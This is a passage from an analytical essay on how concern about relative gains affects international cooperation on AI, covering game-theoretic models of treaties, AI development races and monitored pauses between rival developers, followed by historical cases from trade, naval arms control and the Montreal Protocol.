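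4. The state that withdrew foresaw this. It now gets 12 instead of 11, so it was right to leave.

States keep leaving this way until only two contribute. If either of those two left, the other would be giving up 4 to get 3 and would stop contributing, so the threat of stopping finally keeps both in. The two contributors get 2 each and the three free riders get 6 each.

Barrett gets the same limit from a repeated game in which a state that cheats must make amends by contributing for as many rounds as it cheated, while the others contribute nothing. In a large group, the others lose so much during the punishment that they would all prefer to forgive the cheater and start again, so the threat of punishment does not deter cheating.

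Barrett's most pessimistic result is that treaties tend to keep nearly every state as a member only when there is little to gain from cooperation. With c = 149 and d = 1, full cooperation among 150 states is self-enforcing, but each state gives up 149 to receive 150, for a net gain of 1. With c = 4 and d = 3, full cooperation would make each state better off by 446, but the treaty holds only two contributors. Barrett did not claim that this is inescapable. Linking the treaty to trade gives states another way to punish outsiders, and he credits trade sanctions with preventing free riding on the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

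Verification doesn't solve this problem. Barrett also ran the model assuming that states always keep the treaties they sign, and in the simple version the limit was the same. A treaty that can deter members from leaving can also deter them from cheating, since cheating can harm the others no more than leaving would. Even perfect monitoring of an AI agreement would therefore do nothing to bring in a major developer that declines to join.

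Barrett's states care only about their own payoffs. Adding k to his model gives a result that runs against the usual view of relative gains. Keep five equally weighted states, c = 4 and d = 3, and ask for the smallest group that would rather contribute than stop:

| k | Contributors in the self-enforcing treaty | Net benefit to each, ignoring k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
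| 9 | 5 | 11 |

States with a high k strongly dislike carrying free riders. If one of the five leaves at k = 9, the remaining four would prefer to abandon the agreement, because they mind the fifth getting ahead more than they value the benefit. The fifth knows this and stays. This concern about others getting ahead makes the threat to abandon the agreement credible, though it also keeps a state from joining an agreement that others will maintain without it.

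Concentrated weights have a similar effect. Suppose k is 3 and four states are considering going ahead without a fifth. With equal weights, they need a benefit above 7 and would get 12, so they would go ahead, and a clause saying they will wait for the fifth state is not credible. If each of the four puts 80% of its weight on the fifth, they need more than 13.6, so they would not go ahead and the clause is credible. A dominant rival therefore undermines the dilution Snidal describes and also makes it more plausible that the others will wait for that rival.

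This is limited reassurance, because a treaty that needs all five collapses if one of them misjudges the others or thinks the danger is exaggerated. Barrett assumes identical states, although the United States and China differ, and he says little about partial cooperation. He also notes that most treaties end up with more parties than their entry-into-force clauses require, which suggests to him that these clauses usually help states coordinate rather than deter free riding.

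### Benefits that members can keep to themselves

If members can exclude outsiders from the benefit, a higher k makes joining more attractive. Suppose each member of an exclusive club has a net gain of 6 and outsiders get nothing. The only state outside is then 6 behind every other state and values its position at −6k. Joining would give it 6 and close the gap, so joining is worth 6(1 + k) to it, or 12 at k = 1. The relative-gains concern multiplies the net benefit in this case, whereas with a public good it multiplies the cost.

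But the members may not want to let the excluded rival in. Suppose a member has k = 1 and puts 60% of its weight on that rival. The member values the club at 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 9.6 if the rival stays out, and at 6 plus whatever the rival's participation adds if the rival joins. It therefore prefers to keep the rival out if participation adds less than 3.6.

Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, modelled a leading state that picks a group of contributors and demands a level of effort, which the others can accept or reject. The group can exclude free riders, but only at a cost. A very large leader forms a narrow group that contributes a lot and builds institutions, while a smaller leader forms a broad group that contributes little. If the United States is a very large leader in AI, this suggests a demanding standard among a few close partners. That is the least helpful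 outcome if most of America's relative-gains concern is about China, because q would then stay high. Exclusion also cannot work for some problems, and Stone and colleagues give the example of carbon emissions, where no one can confine the benefits of a reduction to the countries that made it. The benefits of a lower chance of losing control of a powerful model are similarly hard to confine, though members can withhold access to chips, models or technical help.

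An agreement may be able to include more members without becoming shallower. Gilligan (2004) showed that, for a broad class of problems, the trade-off between breadth and depth follows from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. When members can set their policies at different levels, the trade-off disappears. A training standard could therefore set stricter requirements for the developers with the largest training runs than for everyone else. But unequal obligations mean unequal costs, which bring back the relative gains that an equal standard would avoid. Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on k and on who bears the heavier obligations.

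### How concentrated the weights are in frontier AI

Nobody seems to have measured these weights, but public statements offer some hints. When David Sacks argued against slowing down, he measured the American lead in months ahead of China and mentioned no other country. If the US government thinks the same way, China carries well over half of the American weight, and adding France, India or Japan to a deal with China would do little to reduce American concern about relative gains. They may be worth including for other reasons, such as their chip industries or data centres.

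Companies may have more evenly spread weights. An American developer competes with several others at home, and if it had four equally important rivals, the two-party deal in the first table would be worth +4.25 to it. But an industry-wide safety standard is mostly a public good, and having more rivals doesn't help in that case. Barrett also warns against applying his model to firms. If the law allows them to cooperate, they can sign a court-enforceable contract, and if it doesn't, they may be unable to negotiate openly.

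A company and its government can disagree about the same rule because they weight rivals differently. Suppose a standard binds only American developers, costs each party 4 and gives everyone a benefit of 10. A company that puts 20% of its weight on Chinese rivals accepts the standard unless its k is above 7.5. A government that regards the slowdown as a national cost of 4 and puts 80% of its weight on China refuses once its k exceeds about 1.9. The government could therefore oppose a joint slowdown that all the companies would accept.

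One could estimate the weights by offering officials the same deal with different partners and asking how large the partner's gain could be before they would refuse. Under the condition (1 + k)g > kwh, that limit is inversely proportional to the partner's weight. An official who would accept a gain of up to 40 for Britain but only 4 for China puts ten times as much weight on China. One would want to know the ratio of these weights before concluding that a larger group of signatories would make the United States or China more willing to sign.

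## Models of AI races and of a monitored pause

A party that worries about a rival's gains may refuse to sign a safety standard and may also take more risks in its own work. In models of technology races, each competitor decides how much safety to give up for speed, and a disaster hurts everyone, whoever causes it.

### Enmity and the number of competitors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success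 as bad as a disaster if e is 1. When µ is high, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because developers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. In this case, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε faces both a gain and a loss.

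1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains εse/µ.
2. It might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI would then be more dangerous. This costs it ε/n.

No team wants to change its safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = µ/(en)

or full safety if µ is at least en. The risk of disaster, 1 − s, therefore rises with enmity and with the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

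| What teams know | e = 0.5, two teams | e = 0.5, five teams | e = 1, two teams | e = 1, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Their own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Enmity combines how unequal the gains are with how much a party minds the inequality, while Grieco's formula treats these separately. Suppose a safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 0.8 to the loser before they compare their gains. Two teams with k = 0 then have an enmity of 0.2. Under Grieco's formula, rescaled so that winning is worth 1 again, enmity rises to 0.5 at k = 1 and to 1 at k = 4. If a safe AI were worth the same to both teams before the comparison, enmity would be zero at any k.

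In the table, five teams always face a higher risk than two. In Snidal's model of a deal with one partner, by contrast, adding more states weakens relative-gains concerns. In the race, one team takes the whole prize, and Armstrong and colleagues hold e constant however many rivals there are. A team's own safety matters only if it wins. More rivals make winning less likely, so the team has less reason to be careful.

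Adding Snidal's dilution to the race weakens this effect but does not remove it. If the teams with k = 4 each spread their concern equally over their rivals, enmity is 1 with two teams and falls to 0.67 with five. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk with five teams is then 70% instead of 80%, still well above the 50% with two. The risk is somewhat lower if teams mind being behind but get nothing extra from being ahead. It falls from 50% with two teams to 44% with three, returns to 50% with five and reaches 65% with ten.

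Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, in which adding teams can lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. The paper still recommends merging teams in most cases, since splitting them would help only in very specific situations.

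The table also shows that the race is safest when capabilities are unknown, an awkward result for anyone who wants developers to disclose more. When all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. At that level, the runner-up gains nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake. A leader that learns its rival is close behind therefore chooses less safety than one that is far ahead.

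### How decisive the race is

In that model the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck in a race between two states. If one state's performance, meaning its capability minus its safety, exceeds the other's by x, it wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−mx))

Here e is the mathematical constant, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 73% at m = 10 and 99% at m = 50.

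More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities helps. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness, m, is above about 6. In a less decisive race, the leader has little to gain from reducing safety even if its rival is close, and a state that learns it is far behind chooses not to gamble on low safety. Complete ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than private knowledge, however decisive the race is.

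The missile race of the 1950s illustrates what can happen when a state wrongly thinks it is far behind. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as the opposite case, in which a public demonstration showed that the two countries were close and the American programme sped up. Their four cases illustrate the model but can't do much to test it.

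Emery-Xu and colleagues also model races in which the loser's work can cause disasters, as it might if every test is risky. Each state then bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness, so both invest less in safety. They trace enmity to two sources, an existing rivalry and the size of the advantage the technology gives. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain, and even bitter rivals are unlikely to take many risks over a slightly better tank. An agreement can do little about the rivalry, but it might reduce the advantage of winning.

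*The IAEA Solution* models a pact to avert a race, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Competitors can sometimes sustain this pact without outside enforcement, but when technological leadership is very valuable, it averts a race only for some sizes of the gap between them. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

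### Whether a shared danger slows anyone down

If an accident would ruin everyone, it seems that everyone should slow down. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) contains formulas that show why they might not. Let V be the value of the technology, π the probability that it is safe and D the damage from a disaster. The leader pays I to develop it, and S is the share of the value that goes to a follower. The two payoffs are

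Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Subtracting one from the other removes D, so a party prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however bad the disaster would be. The common benefit B cancelled out of the gap between two signatories in the same way.

Suppose I = 1, S = 0.2, π = 0.5, D = 10 and V = 10. Leading is then worth −2 and following −4, so each side tries to lead even though it expects a net loss. If the follower's share S rose above 0.4, neither would want to lead. Dividing the prize more equally can thus remove the incentive to lead, but increasing D cannot, because D lowers both payoffs by the same amount. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that with several players, D still cancels when comparing any two of them.

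The result depends on the follower facing the same disaster whatever it does, and it changes if one party's restraint can lead the other to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that advance until they choose to stop for good, with the more advanced firm's technology setting the risk for both. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither advances past the point where another step would raise its profits by a smaller percentage than the added chance of losing everything, even if its rival stood still.

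1. A firm that reaches this point after its rival has stopped will stop too.
2. If both are still active there, either can stop and rely on the other to follow.
3. Since each prefers this to going on together, neither continues.

The argument extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it stop and face the same choice. So if firms have good enough information, extra competitors need not cause the race to the bottom that Armstrong and colleagues describe. The game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) also allows any number of companies, but it lacks this shared danger. A company that develops unsafely risks only its own payoff, so its rivals have less reason to want a common rule.

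If news of a stop takes too long to arrive, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by stopping alone. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, both race in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can make matters worse at moderate levels of trust, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, but very fast detection removes this problem.

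*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a constant fraction g of full development speed. Disaster is possible only when the leading model is ahead of safety research. A firm's profit is exp(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. The exponent has the same form as Grieco's formula, but here a rival's progress hurts the firm by taking its business, not by causing envy or fear.

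With a constant risk λ whenever the frontier is ahead of safety, the two firms are better off keeping pace with safety than racing if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose two firms' profits each grow 20% a year when both advance at full speed, and safety research moves half as fast. The firms should then prefer to pace themselves once the risk exceeds 10% a year, but they may still race. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, both racing and pacing are equilibria at intermediate risks, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at high risks. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

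### The price of deterring a breakout

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) puts a value on that kind of information. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower who agree to pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. Either may secretly break out of the pause. Each values survival at Y = 1, apart from any power it holds, and strategic control at Z = 4. They split control equally if both pause or both race, but a side that breaks out successfully takes all of it.

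| What a party does | Chance of catastrophe | Its share of control | Cost | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pauses, as the rival does | 10% | Half | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breaks out while the rival waits | 20% | All | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Races, as the rival does | 40% | Half | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waits while the rival advances | 20% | None | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A party's payoff is calculated by adding the value of survival to the party's share of control, multiplying the sum by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and subtracting the cost. For a mutual pause, the payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The four payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides race if there is no monitoring.

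The prisoner's dilemma comes from Z, the part of the payoff that one side can gain only at the other's expense. With the other numbers fixed and Z below 2, each side would do better to pause regardless of what its rival did. The game is chicken when Z is between 2 and about 2.7, and a prisoner's dilemma when Z is higher.

Monitoring can make the pause hold. The four payoffs are C (cooperation), T (breakout), R (racing) and S (waiting). Inspectors discover a breakout at an average rate of m per month, and the other side can still respond effectively for w months after the breakout begins.

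1. A breakout escapes discovery throughout the response window with probability e^(−mw) and then pays T. If inspectors discover it in time, the other side restarts, both race and the cheater gets R. The threat to restart is credible because racing, at 1.0, beats waiting, at 0.6.
2. Cheating therefore does not pay if e^(−mw)(T − R) ≤ C − R. Taking logarithms turns this into m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]. With Gan's payoffs, ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.
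3. Monitoring costs each side ηm. Neither will pay more than C − R, its gain from cooperating instead of racing.

Together these give the condition for an agreement:

ηξ/w ≤ C − R

The least monitoring that deters a breakout must not burden either side by more than that side gains from cooperating. Gan sets η at 27, so the response window must be at least 27 × 0.383/1.5 = 6.89 months.

This provides only modest security. With a window of 12 months, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would catch only 32% of breakouts in time. It deters because a cheater would lose enough if caught. Even if both sides spent as much on monitoring as they were willing to, a breakout would succeed about 51% of the time. A government that wanted to limit that chance to 10% would need monitoring that cost 5.2, several times the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

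Gan does not use Grieco's k, but it can be added to the model. If the parties also enjoy being ahead, a breakout is worth 3.2 + 2.6k, since the cheater ends up 2.6 ahead. At k = 0.1 the response window has to be about 8.9 months, and above roughly k = 0.28 even 12 months is too short. If the parties only dislike being behind, k lowers the value of waiting, which is not part of the condition. Monitoring that suffices for parties indifferent to their relative position therefore also suffices for parties that fear falling behind, however large their k. Those that fear falling behind still need more trust in their rival.

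### Why the response window shrinks

If the follower breaks out of the pause, the response window is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader minus the time the leader needs to restart. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up. At first, 81% of its progress comes from diffusion (learning what the leader already knows). As the gap closes, it has less to learn from the leader and must rely on its own slower research.

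The pause stops capability research, but the parties keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that starts immediately, with the same amount of progress to make. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. It falls below the necessary 6.89 months at month 18.9, even though neither side has cheated and the capability gap is unchanged. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost more than the parties gain.

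If compute doubled every three months, this date would be month 10.9. An agreement that also froze installed compute should stop the clock in this model, since a later breakout would have no more chips to work with than an earlier one. The other results show how sensitive the date is:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
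| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader would hold 45% of control in a race | 25.7 |
| Leader would hold 55% | 10.8 |
| Leader would hold 60% | 2.9 |

The example ends at month 31.8, and deterrence has not failed by then. After that, too little of the 36-month pause remains for a breakout, so the leader restarts on schedule before the follower can catch up. Matching the follower's safety research to the leader's makes the pause itself safer. Gan represents this by lowering the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cooperation more valuable and breaking out less tempting.

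The effect of unequal shares is the most relevant to relative gains. Gan assumes that the pause preserves the split of control that a race would produce. If that split is 55% for the leader and 45% for the follower, the follower's gain from cooperating falls only from 1.5 to 1.44, while its gain from a breakout over racing rises from 2.2 to 2.32. These small changes shorten the time the pause can hold by eight months. If the agreement instead gave each side half of control, even though the leader would have held 55% in a race, the same formulas imply that the pause could hold until about month 18. A leader that insists on keeping its whole advantage may therefore shorten the agreement.

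When rivals are closely matched, a cheater can catch up sooner. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind and relying only on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. No agreement can start at Gan's baseline monitoring cost, but one could at half that cost. Between rivals of equal capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so Gan asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, the pause can hold until month 12.4, but if it takes only six, the pause can't hold at all.

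A third equal party would make cooperation harder still. Gan's model has two parties. Suppose instead that three split control equally, a successful breakout still took all of it, and every other number stayed the same. Cooperation would be worth 1.9 to each, racing 0.6 and a breakout 3.2. The response window would have to be 14.4 months, and a party that discovered a breakout would gain nothing by restarting. As in Armstrong's race, more competitors mean a smaller expected share for each, while the prize for winning outright stays the same. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* argues that violations are also easier to observe among a few laboratories, although each deal still takes effort to set up and verify.

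### How much to make of the dates

Gan says that the dates depend on his inputs and that no evidence guides the values of Y and Z. If Z were 8 instead of 4, the same formulas would put the last month at about 11. The paper is a single-author preprint. Gan used Anthropic's model Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, then checked the output himself. The main figures are easy to reproduce by hand, so the inputs seem a greater worry than the algebra or code.

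The chances of catastrophe in the payoff table are one such input, and they are milder than those in Gan's own simulation of AI development, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time and a completed 36-month pause does so 2.3% of the time. With the simulation's figures, the leader would at first rather wait than race in response to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. In a safer version, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. A greater common danger does not always make this agreement easier, because it can also make retaliation too dangerous to threaten.

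Gan also treats the follower as having won once it passes the paused leader. In his simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The follower's breakout is decisive only if it can use its temporary lead before then, for instance to coerce the other side. If the winner is instead whoever reaches that milestone first, the follower has much less reason to cheat, and only the leader's breakout might need deterring.

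The cost of monitoring covers resources such as inspectors and equipment, but not the secrets that inspections might expose. Adding a fixed security loss of 0.3 for each side would move the last month from 18.9 to about 12, and a loss above 0.64 would prevent the agreement from starting. Gan also leaves out false alarms and repeated renewals, which could shorten or lengthen the agreement.

Even when every condition holds, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. A party that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too, regardless of monitoring, because being caught would only return both to the race. Under Gan's condition, a pause can hold between parties that expect each other to comply, but that expectation may have to come from something other than inspections.

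## Historical cases of trade, technology and arms agreements

Modelers assume a motive for each party and work out what it will do, but historians have to infer the motive from what a government did, and documents are not always reliable evidence of it. A negotiator may complain about a rival's gains just to get better terms, or may hide a real fear of falling behind because it looks weak. In Grieco's formula, a government with a k above zero will give up some of its own gain to reduce its partner's, so evidence that a government knowingly did this is a better sign of relative-gains concerns than any speech about fair shares.

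The surviving record also favors talks that took place. Governments that expect a rival to gain too much may never open talks, which leaves few documents to study. All four cases below ended in some kind of agreement, so they can show how negotiators dealt with concerns about relative gains, but not how often those concerns prevent agreement.

### The Tokyo Round codes

In the Tokyo Round of trade negotiations, which ended in 1979, governments cut tariffs and agreed on codes for non-tariff barriers, the rules and practices that keep imports out without taxing them. Grey's *The GATT "Codes" on "Non-Tariff Measures"* evaluates the codes on technical standards, import licensing, customs valuation, government procurement and subsidies.

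In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco used the codes to test realism against the institutionalism of Keohane and others. He followed compliance, disputes and attempts to write further rules from 1980 to 1987. His main example was the European Community, which he thought resisted stronger rules in some areas because it expected the United States to gain more from them. The Community had signed the codes, so on this reading its concern about relative gains limited cooperation but did not prevent it.

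Nobody measured the gains in a common unit. The value of a procurement code, for instance, depends on which firms later win the contracts. Governments could adjust how the gains were divided only indirectly, by choosing which agencies and products a code covered. They could also keep the benefits among themselves by applying the new rules only to signatories. Kemper (1980), writing for the World Bank, warned that countries that stayed out would lose those benefits.

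Ordinary protectionism would also explain much of this behaviour. A government that buys telephone equipment from its own manufacturers has a reason to keep foreign bidders out even if it doesn't care how much those bidders would earn. Grieco's reading holds only if the Community turned down rules from which it expected to benefit overall, whereas the protectionist reading requires only that it expected its own suppliers to lose.

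Baldwin and Clarke, in *Game Modelling the Tokyo Round of Tariff Negotiations*, modelled the tariff talks as a game in which the United States and the Community each minimised its own welfare loss. They concluded that such a model may closely match the negotiators' decisions. This is some evidence against a large k, though it concerns tariffs rather than the codes. It is also hard to identify the specific military danger or threat of extortion that Fearon requires, since the United States was defending most of the Community's members at the time.

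### American policy towards Japanese industry

The United States was also defending Japan, which many Americans saw as an economic threat by the late 1980s. The National Academies trace this anxiety to stagnant American productivity, large trade deficits and the setbacks of American high-technology companies, while Japan was doing well on the same measures.

Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examines three disputes from this period, over a fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. He found that officials worried about Japan's relative gains in all three. The worry affected policy on the fighter and satellites more than on television, where the administration of George H. W. Bush declined to subsidise an American industry.

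Japan and the United States planned to develop the FS-X fighter from the American F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Japan Steps Up to a Stronger Defense* put the cost at more than $8.2 billion for at least 130 aircraft. Critics in Congress feared that Japan would use what it learned from the project to build airliners. Chinworth records a broader accusation that Japan turned technology from American defence systems into commercial products. In 1989 the Bush administration reopened the deal, obtained about 40% of the production work for American firms, and restricted Japan's access to sensitive flight-control software.

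The demand to withhold software is better evidence of relative-gains concerns than the demand for production work. Production work earns money, so a government with a k of zero would also ask for it. Withholding software earned American firms little directly and made a joint aircraft harder to build, which looks more like accepting a loss to limit a partner's gain. Even so, officials may have been protecting American aircraft makers' future sales, which would still be an absolute gain.

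The satellite dispute is weaker evidence of a relative-gains motive. The United States had threatened sanctions under "Super 301", a provision of its 1988 trade law aimed at unfair practices. It dropped the threat in June 1990, when Japan agreed to new procurement procedures that let American firms compete for more of its satellites. More sales would be an absolute gain for those firms. According to Sato, Kosuge and van Fenema (1999), Japan largely complied with the terms, although they were not legally binding. Public tenders made compliance fairly easy to see, and Japan had a large export market to lose.

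The timing seems to support Mastanduno. Washington had shared technology with Japan for decades when the Soviet Union was its main concern. In May 1990, as the Cold War was ending, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote that the old reasons for collaborating with allies on defence technology had weakened somewhat. In the terms of the earlier models, the United States was giving less weight to its position relative to the Soviet Union and more to its position relative to Japan. But American industry was also losing ground in those years, so a government that cared only about its own prosperity would have hardened its policy at about the same time.

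### The Washington Naval Treaty

In the 1922 treaty the parties could at least state the division in tons. Five powers agreed to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers. The text, *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy, and Japan* (1922), in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, contains these totals:

| Power | Capital ships, tons | Share of US limit | Aircraft carriers, tons |
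| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

Japan had the clearest relative-gains objection. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, Japanese planners had calculated that they needed 70% of the strength of either the American or British fleet to win in the western Pacific. Under the final limits, 70% would have given Japan another 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. The dispute held up the conference until Japan accepted the lower ratio in exchange for a ban on new fortifications in the Pacific.

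The ban covered Guam and the Philippines on the American side, Hong Kong on the British side and several of Japan's island groups, but not Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet would therefore have had to fight near Japan without a strong base nearby, and a Japanese fleet at 60% would have been safer than the ratio implied. In Powell's terms, the negotiators kept the gap in tonnage but made it harder to exploit.

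Japan accepted a gap that had become less dangerous, which suggests, by the test proposed earlier, that in 1922 it feared attack more than it cared about rank. But it had other reasons to sign. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* reports that moderates in Japan feared the cost of an arms race. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, saw that the treaty would also shrink the American fleet.

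Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku later put Katō's point more bluntly. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes him as calling the agreement "a treaty to restrict the other parties", since Japan could not win a building race against America. He was comparing the 60% with what Japan would have had without a treaty, not with the 70% it had asked for. By that standard, the treaty may have improved Japan's relative position, so Japan's decision to sign does not show that it was indifferent to relative gains.

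France seems to have cared more about rank. It asked for 350,000 tons, slightly more than Japan's limit, and accepted half that only after concessions on cruisers and submarines. American motives were partly domestic. According to the U.S. Navy's history, President Warren Harding saw political capital in a popular cause. Voters had just rejected the previous administration's agenda, which included a plan for more than 50 major warships, so some of the ships the United States offered to give up might never have been built.

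The treaty had no inspectors. Each power had to tell the others the dates when it laid the keel of a replacement ship and completed it, and the ship's displacement and main dimensions. A power could lay a keel 17 years after the old ship's completion and bring the replacement into service after 20, which allowed three years for construction. In that time, rivals had a good chance of noticing a secret battleship through a consul near the shipyards or local newspapers. The parties therefore largely escaped the conflict between transparency and security that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use to explain why arms control is rare.

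Compliance was harder to verify in other respects, because outsiders could not easily check a ship's standard displacement, which was its weight when ready for sea but without fuel. The treaty also limited each smaller warship to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number, and navies responded by building cruisers up to those limits. In the London treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their cruisers, and the signatories agreed not to lay down replacement capital ships before 1937, as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* records.

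Any signatory could end the Washington treaty for all of them, from the end of 1936 at the earliest, by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, after the United States and Britain refused to grant it an equal limit. Japan objected to the ratio itself, so fear of cheating is a poor explanation. Fear of attack alone doesn't explain much either, since the Pacific bases were still frozen. But Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931, aircraft had improved, and officers who resented the ratio had gained influence. Although the negotiators had scheduled a conference after eight years to consider technical change, they had no comparable remedy for a signatory that wanted a different order in Asia.

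### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics, but these chemicals damage the ozone layer. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, according to *Global environmental politics*, and 170 states had joined by September 1999. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) treats relative gains mostly as a problem of competition between companies.

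American companies expected strict rules at home whatever other countries did. They feared that American regulation alone would put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors that did not bear the same costs. The Montreal Protocol removed that disadvantage, so their concern about falling behind was a reason to support it. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, similarly argues that the protocol served to impose on the world a level of protection that the United States already enforced.

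Others suspected that DuPont, the largest American producer, would gain too much. It had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s, according to Maxwell (1997). DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986, and Falkner (2005) recounts in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that many observers thought it was betting on its technical strength to capture the market for substitutes. It did spend more than any rival on finding them, over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. But DeSombre finds that it had stopped this research in the early 1980s and resumed it only in 1986, so it did not enter the talks with a finished replacement to sell.

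The parties divided the burden by percentages. Developed countries were to cut their use of the main CFCs to half of their own 1986 levels by 1999. Equal percentage cuts leave each country's share unchanged, much as the naval ratio did. The United States and the European Community were the two main parties. In an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, an American negotiator recalled that his chief spent most of the final session in a back room, arguing over the target year and the percentage. By Fearon's standard, such hard bargaining over terms is not enough to show a relative-gains motive.

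Once substitutes appeared, the parties moved much faster, replacing the 50% cut with a full phase-out by 1996. A two-thirds majority could tighten the schedules for chemicals already covered, and the change bound every party six months after notification. States had therefore accepted that others might later raise their costs without their consent, which the naval powers probably would not have done.

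Developing countries had done little to cause ozone depletion and had the most growth to lose. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* sets out their terms, as later amended. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled substances per person each year could delay its obligations by ten years. Its ability to comply would "depend upon" money and technology from richer countries. If it reported that this help had been inadequate, the other parties could not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to consider the matter.

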